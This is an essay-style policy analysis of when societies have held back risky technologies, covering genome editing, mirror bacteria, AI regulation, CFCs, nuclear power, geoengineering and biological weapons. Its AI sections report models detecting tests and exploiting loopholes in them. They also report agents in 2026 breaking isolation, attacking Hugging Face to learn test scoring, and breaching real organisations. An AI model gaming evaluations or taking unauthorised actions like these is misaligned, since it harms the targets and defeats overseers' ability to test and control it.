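No treaty followed, but many countries prohibit heritable genome editing. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited the practice and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015 the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. China has made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In May 2025, scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

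This restraint has been easier to maintain because few people need the technology. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Many people would also object to designing children even if the method were safe. But investors are becoming interested. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

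### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins, for example, use left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, and in principle someone could build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned against building mirror bacteria in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in Science. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The group thought building one would take at least ten years. They recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged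 that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so the warning relies entirely on inference from known biology. It persuaded people whose own research was at stake, including Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The proposal is a case of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because research on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, would continue. Deciding where that research should stop is difficult. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make those drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists debated that boundary at meetings in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. These recommendations are not legally binding. Following them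 would mean giving up very little for now, because no company sells anything that requires a mirror bacterium. The technology is still at the early stage when, according to Collingridge, it is easiest to change course.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

AI had passed that stage before most governments considered restricting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm comes.

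The dilemma is worse for risks that depend on future systems. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cyberattacks, but the evidence for these future risks consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control.

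More testing may not settle whether a model is dangerous. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The NIH did not have this problem with bacteria, whose survival in an animal's gut does not depend on whether anyone is observing them. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

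A serious argument for waiting is that a rule based on a mistaken theory imposes burdens immediately, and the agencies and companies that adapt to it may then resist changing it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants policymakers to establish first what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, makes the narrower case that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar reasoning in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. He wrote that any approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

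Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof can prevent researchers from getting that proof. Much of the evidence belongs to the companies that a rule would restrict. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident. Companies may even avoid writing dangers down. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in a lawsuit.

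A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped engineers disregard warnings. Nine flights can prove little about safety, because even if every launch had a one in four chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 0.75^9, or about 7.5%.

They also question the motives behind recent demands for more evidence about AI, which they compare with almost identical statements by defenders of tobacco in 1965 and by an opponent of climate policy in 1990. They report that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had company ties that the article did not disclose. These are reasons to read such demands carefully, but a person with shares in an AI company can still be right that the evidence is thin.

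The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do it, much as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

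They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Several would be cheap. If a compute threshold decides only who has to register, setting it badly means that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also recommends that governments require more reporting from frontier developers.

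This reply is convincing on disclosure but does not extend to a moratorium, which is about as substantive as regulation can be. By the paper's reasoning, ignorance might justify postponing a moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium need an additional argument, such as Arrow and Fisher's point about irreversible steps. They could also follow the biologists of 1974 and propose a short halt to a few defined activities, with a plan for what to learn in the meantime.

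### A prediction from 2012

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that evidence would make much difference. They could find hardly any case of a developed economy slowing a hard-to-define, obviously profitable technology used across many industries because of speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power came closest, but its economic benefits were fairly modest, it belonged to one sector, it was clear what a ban would cover, and its risks were immediate.

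They considered what would happen before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is coming. Before that moment, they argued, a government trying to stop AGI would also have to restrict ordinary AI that people already find useful, because nobody can say exactly where such AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI without reaching a definite conclusion. Enforcement also looked hopeless to them, because they saw no way to stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing an approved formula with a better machine-learning program. After the Sputnik moment, they argued, the value of AGI would be so obvious that some countries would keep developing it while diplomats were still negotiating. Like Kurzweil, they also warned that a ban could leave the technology to the least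 scrupulous developers.

Goertzel and Pitt were building an AGI system and recommended developing AGI sooner rather than later, so the conclusion served their interests. Even so, the pattern they describe fits the biological cases.

| Technology | What the proposed halt covered | Commercial use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | None |
| Heritable genome editing, 2019 | Children from edited embryos | Almost none |
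| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Creation of a whole mirror bacterium | None |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | All development, until it is safe and has public support | Present-day AI sells in most industries |

Goertzel and Pitt predicted that governments would not ban AGI or slow it down. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that countries have successfully regulated many technologies at the international level. That is true, but it counters the prediction only if those technologies were as vague, profitable and widespread as AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also described Goertzel and Pitt as predicting that governments would not regulate AGI, which is a broader claim because much regulation doesn't affect the pace of development.

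Part of the original argument no longer holds, because lawmakers have found that they can use a compute threshold instead of defining AGI. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, did some of what researchers had warned about. OpenAI was testing a large group of them on cybersecurity tasks when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack. METR believes they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

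Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. So for at least four days, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI did. This supports the case for mandatory incident reports, although developers can only report incidents they have noticed.

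There were other incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

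In these incidents, AI agents took unauthorised actions in large numbers and against real targets, so the risk of such action is no longer only theoretical. OpenAI was able to contain its agents, so the incidents do not amount to loss of control, and they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. The dispute is now mostly about how far to extrapolate from them. A sceptic can attribute them to badly run tests that engineers will learn to run properly, while someone more worried expects the same behaviour to continue in systems that will be harder to stop.

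### What governments did

The companies paused some of their own work after the incidents, and Washington chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

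Federal officials have taken a few other steps. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The United States has also agreed to talks with China on AI. Casar and Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence remains a proposal.

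California had acted before the incidents. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it includes cases where a model escapes its developer's control. Nobody had observed such a catastrophe when the legislature passed the law. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

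Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But in July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

So far, Goertzel and Pitt have been right about bans. None of these measures stops a developer from training a more powerful model, even after incidents that might count as their Sputnik moment. The broader claim that speculative risks will not lead to any regulation of such a useful technology was already wrong when California passed SB 53. Governments have mostly adopted rules that require companies to disclose what they know, which are the easiest rules to justify on incomplete evidence.

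### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many Americans would go further, but the results depend on the question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans a different question about a pause that spring and estimated that 51% supported it and 25% opposed it.

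The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it is proven safe, so it does not measure support for abandonment. Some of the second group may expect that proof soon.

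In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. This is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because the question made the trade-off explicit. But Gallup did not mention China or specify how much slower development would be. All four surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

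## Why some valuable civilian technologies were given up

Goertzel and Pitt found almost no precedents for holding back a technology like AI. Other writers have compiled long lists of technologies that people passed up, but the lists mix very different cases.

Maas thinks people undercount restraint, but in many of the cases in his Verfassungsblog essay, nobody was worried about risk. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing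 about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. These delays suggest that useful technologies don't always arrive as soon as they are possible, but they are poor evidence that a society can decide to do without one.

A sceptic can also object that many abandoned technologies were just bad investments, which take no restraint to drop. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, tried to answer this objection by looking for cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for vaccines. It also names chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), airships and genetically modified crops as plausible cases the group has not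 studied. CFCs, which other researchers have studied in detail, are the clearest example of a worldwide phase-out.

### CFCs and the value of a substitute

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but opposed restrictions until then. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

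Consumers acted against CFCs before the US government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, but European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

After that the pressure faded. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while they could still get CFCs.

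In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions, and that September the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont's managers said they had acted on the scientific evidence, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that they also saw a chance to make more money. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits, whereas the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs. They had little reason to fight the switch, because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Without a treaty, DuPont also expected strict American rules that would not restrain its European rivals.

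The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. DuPont supported limits before measurements had confirmed that chlorine caused the ozone hole, so proof alone can't explain its change of position. But science did affect when the company left the business. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced a phase-out, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

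US Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several federal agencies questioned the science and opposed deep cuts, while the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a strong treaty. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. In June Reagan overruled Hodel's side on every disputed point, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which first published the council's analysis.

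The United States, 23 other countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze the use of CFCs at the 1986 level and required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated the cost of a similar programme to the United States up to 2075 and its benefits to Americans born by then.

| Who takes part | Costs | Benefits |
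|---|---|---|
| Most countries | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| The United States alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |

Most of the benefit comes from avoided skin cancer deaths, which the EPA had to project over many decades. The figures could be wrong by a factor of ten and still favour the treaty. The second row matters more as a precedent, because it shows that the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if every other country had gone on as before. Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, made this point in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* and attributes part of the ozone treaty's success to this gain. The United States saw no comparable gain in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

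The treaty gave other countries reasons to join. Its members agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, so no country could take over the market by refusing to sign. Poor countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing quickly, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the rich countries set up a fund to help them, and the members agreed to end production by 2000. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

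The world replaced CFCs without giving up refrigeration because substitutes were available. Replacing a dangerous ingredient in this way is much easier than doing without the product. The companies that supported the ban did not get everything they wanted. Makers of circuit boards switched to cleaning with water, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals. Congress also taxed producers' extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

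### Nuclear power and the cost of opposition

Nuclear power also has obvious substitutes, but the main one, coal, is more dangerous. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023) cites estimates from Our World in Data that air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. Countries that turned against nuclear power were reacting to accidents and to a fear of radiation that nuclear weapons had done much to create.

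The United States never banned nuclear power. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, in 1964, and similar groups later grew into national organisations. They couldn't defeat the industry in Congress, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No reactor started in the United States between 1978 and 2013 went on to produce power. AI Impacts isn't sure whether the activists meant to make reactors unaffordable or the regulators just had no reason to care about cost.

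The high cost of American nuclear power, which makes it look like another bad investment, may be a result of the restraint. The investment bank Lazard estimated in 2020 that electricity from new American reactors cost $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, against $44 to $73 for natural gas. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer designs, so they had less chance to learn. South Korea kept building, and its construction costs are about a quarter of the American ones. That doesn't prove that American reactors would have become cheap, but it does mean that present prices aren't enough to judge whether a technology was worth having.

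AI Impacts estimated the value of the nuclear power that the United States has given up. It supposed that better-regulated reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year. Replacing coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year but almost no money directly. Since gas has already replaced much of America's coal, the gas comparison is closer to the choice the country now faces. Replacing either fuel would also avoid climate damage, which AI Impacts values at $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

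Germany gave up nuclear power through an explicit political decision. Regulation and protest had stopped new reactor construction after 1982, and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens later planned a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed this plan, but in 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation. After huge protests in Germany, Merkel decided to close every German reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing roughly half of the reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and killed 1,100 people a year through extra air pollution. They valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at only $0.2 billion a year.

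Italian voters chose to give up nuclear power. In 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70% to 80% of them took the anti-nuclear side in a referendum, and the country closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government called this a mistake that had cost over €50 billion and began planning new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

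France had the same technology as Germany and Italy and heard the same news, yet it produces about 70% of its electricity from reactors. The physics and economics of reactors are therefore unlikely to explain why Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power. France's continued use also means that the world as a whole never gave it up. The French government announced its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate.

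### Solar geoengineering and the judgment of scientists

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. No government has tried it, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

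Most of the restraint on geoengineering came from scientists, who at first avoided discussing it. Before 2006, journals published only one or two papers on the subject a year because researchers regarded it as taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, published an article calling for research. By 2009, journals were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Crutzen could break the taboo by himself because the field was small and he had great prestige in it.

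Field experiments in geoengineering remained rare. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and funding agencies usually followed their advice. Environmental groups campaigned against the few proposed experiments. For example, a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test its equipment. The team called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard later ended the project. The restraint sustained itself because critics said that nobody had shown the method to be safe, and their opposition kept researchers from testing whether it was.

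AI Impacts considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but this is disputed. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) leaves open whether large-scale use could be worse than climate change. In September 2025, more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and could have dangerous effects, such as winter warming in northern Eurasia (Kaufman, 2025, *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*). If they are right, geoengineering would never have produced the trillions in benefits, and the scientists stopped a bad idea early.

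### Challenge trials and one-sided blame

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they vaccinate a few dozen volunteers and then deliberately infect them, and the trial takes about two months. Researchers have run such trials for malaria, cholera, influenza and other diseases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part, but the first challenge trial for the disease began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

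AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023) traces the caution to the ethics committees that must approve research on people (institutional review boards, in the United States). Congress created the system in 1974 after a series of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and at the Willowbrook School, researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. A board that approves a harmful trial can expect public disgrace. Researchers get the credit for a successful trial, and hardly anyone notices the people who die because a board blocked a good one. Researchers also can't appeal a refusal.

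The final stage of testing for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began in July 2020 and took four months. AI Impacts estimated that replacing it with a challenge trial might have made the vaccines available two months earlier, saving the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. This estimate spreads the pandemic's total harm evenly over 25 months and subtracts two months' worth. A different method, which compares deaths before and after the vaccine became available, gives only 20,000 lives saved.

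Even the smaller number may be too high. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have prepared a trial by July 2020, six months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but it also reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and at best about eight. Factories also might not have been ready to make the vaccine sooner. Still, the boards' incentives are one-sided, with or without a pandemic. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

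### Who could have collected the money

The total benefits to humanity are large, but they tempt only those who could get a good part of them. The table below compares AI Impacts' estimates of the value forgone with what a single company or country might have gained.

| Technology | Total value forgone | Gain to one company or country |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
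| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year in one country | Unclear, since much of it is cleaner air for everyone |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine maker |

Geoengineering is the clearest example of a valuable technology that no single actor has a strong reason to use. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less. An oil company might like to remove the pressure to stop burning oil, but the largest ones earn $10 billion to $25 billion a year, and spraying particles into the atmosphere could use up much of that profit. Large countries would gain about $10 billion a year, but they might face a diplomatic crisis for doing it.

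Even the vaccine makers had less to gain than one might expect from the death toll. Castillo and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the capacity to make one more course of vaccine a year was worth about $6,200 to society, but the makers charged $4 to $60 a course. They would also have sold most of the same doses two months later.

AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Its summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says that the temptation may have been nearer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. That seriously weakens the cases as evidence that people can resist a fortune. They better support the narrower claim that a regulator or a profession can block something of great public value for decades when no powerful group would profit from it.

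### Decisions that governments are reversing

Several countries are returning to nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that would allow reactors again. Many Europeans changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off much of their gas. Climate change has also made nuclear power more attractive, because it provides steady electricity without carbon emissions.

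Nuclear power has gained rich new customers in the United States. C3 News Mag reported that Constellation Energy plans to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, and that Amazon has invested in small reactors. The owner closed the Three Mile Island reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, not because of the accident, which destroyed the reactor next to it. Demand from data centres has also improved the economic case for small reactors, according to a JPMorgan report cited in Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*.

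President Trump signed orders in May 2025 that set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation add to the risk of cancer. AI Impacts had the impression that scientists no longer favour the commission's radiation models. But *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes the changes as undermining nuclear regulation in the service of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says officials are using a supposed AI arms race with China as a pretext for discarding safety limits that were kept throughout the Cold War.

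Supersonic passenger flight may also return. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people below hear as a boom. In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for months to see whether residents would get used to the booms, and about a quarter said they never could. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Concorde, the British and French airliner, could then fly at full speed only over the sea. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only the two countries' national airlines bought it. It might have failed even without the ban, so here too it is hard to tell how much was restraint and how much was a bad investment.

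In June 2025, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise limit. He presented faster flight as a matter of American leadership, but engineering had also weakened the case for a ban. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic's test aircraft had broken the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. A noise limit would restrict the harm itself and leave engineers free to find ways to fly supersonically without causing it. Regulators could have written one in 1973, although no supersonic aircraft of the time would have met it.

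The restraint on geoengineering is weakening more slowly. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present it as an emergency remedy, and Kaufman finds scientists more willing to consider it as forecasts of warming get worse. In 2025, a British government agency began funding research that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell its reflective particles to governments, raised $60 million. Such a company has a private interest in seeing the technology used, an interest that AI Impacts could not find in 2023.

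Governments have shown no wish to bring back CFCs. In 2016 they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too, which had replaced CFCs in many products but also warm the climate. Once manufacturers had redesigned their products around other chemicals, nobody stood to gain much from CFCs. But people still wanted steady electricity and fast travel, so they could still reconsider the bans on nuclear power and supersonic flight.

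### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI developers can charge for what they make. AI Impacts expected them to capture the value of their technology more easily than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering, and pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. AI differs from all three cases in this respect, so people who cite them as precedents have to explain why developers would still hold back when the incentive to proceed is much stronger.

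AI also has no obvious substitute. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits with less danger, but they can't replace a single system that writes software, answers customers and reads contracts. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would profit from a restriction, as DuPont did. AI may have some, because a halt to training larger models would let the leading developers keep selling their current ones without paying for the next. But it would also take away their competitors' chance to overtake them, and investors who paid for much stronger systems would lose most of the gains they hoped for.

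A taboo on AI like the one that held back geoengineering would have been easier to establish decades ago, before AI had a large body of research and many people had built careers on it. One respected scientist was enough to end the silence on geoengineering, but Hinton's warnings about AI have not persuaded most of his colleagues to stop working on it.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel, because frontier training also needs large, expensive buildings that neighbours can oppose. Campaigns against data centres have already begun, and the history of Bodega Bay suggests that local protests can grow into national movements. Rules that raised the cost of each training run might slow AI without a ban. But a regulator can see that someone is building a reactor, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. AI Impacts points out that most nuclear risks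 grow with the number of plants, so stopping half of them removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a policy as effective as America's restraint on reactors would not be enough.

No country has a body that can refuse an AI training run the way boards can refuse a medical trial. Like those boards, it would probably be cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster but not for a cure that came late. For vaccines, this caution may have led to many deaths. Whether it is a reason to create such a body for AI depends on how likely an AI disaster is.

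Grace thinks the temptation to build dangerous AI is partly a mistake. She argues that a system that would probably destroy the world when switched on would be worthless to its makers, so they would have no more economic incentive to build it than to build a machine for spreading caviar on roads. This argument works only if the people in charge believe in the danger and expect to suffer from it themselves. Grace accepts that they may be wrong about the risk, or may care more about success now than about later harm. Amodei takes the danger seriously but still expects to build the technology safely.

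## Weapons given up while rivals remained

Italy could close its reactors without fearing the countries that kept theirs, but a state that gives up a weapon has to consider what an adversary could still do with it. Some states have taken that risk, mostly when they had another way to protect themselves.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The US Army began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the 1960s it had several agents ready for use, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. These weapons might well have worked. Trials over the Pacific suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area.

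Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and refer separately to a Chemical Warfare Program and a Biological Research Program. The separation mattered because Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation and gave up only biological weapons and all non-defensive research on them.

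The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker reconstructed Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Commanders could not rely on a weapon that took days to work, depended on the wind and might infect their own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Poorer countries could also copy American work cheaply, a danger Joy later stressed.

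Nixon also had political reasons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near an army test site for nerve gas, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons was an easy way to answer the critics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making the weapons, but Nixon overruled them. According to the National Security Archive, neither he nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentioned the decision in his memoirs. The omission may mean they didn't think they were giving up much.

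In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided to give up the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

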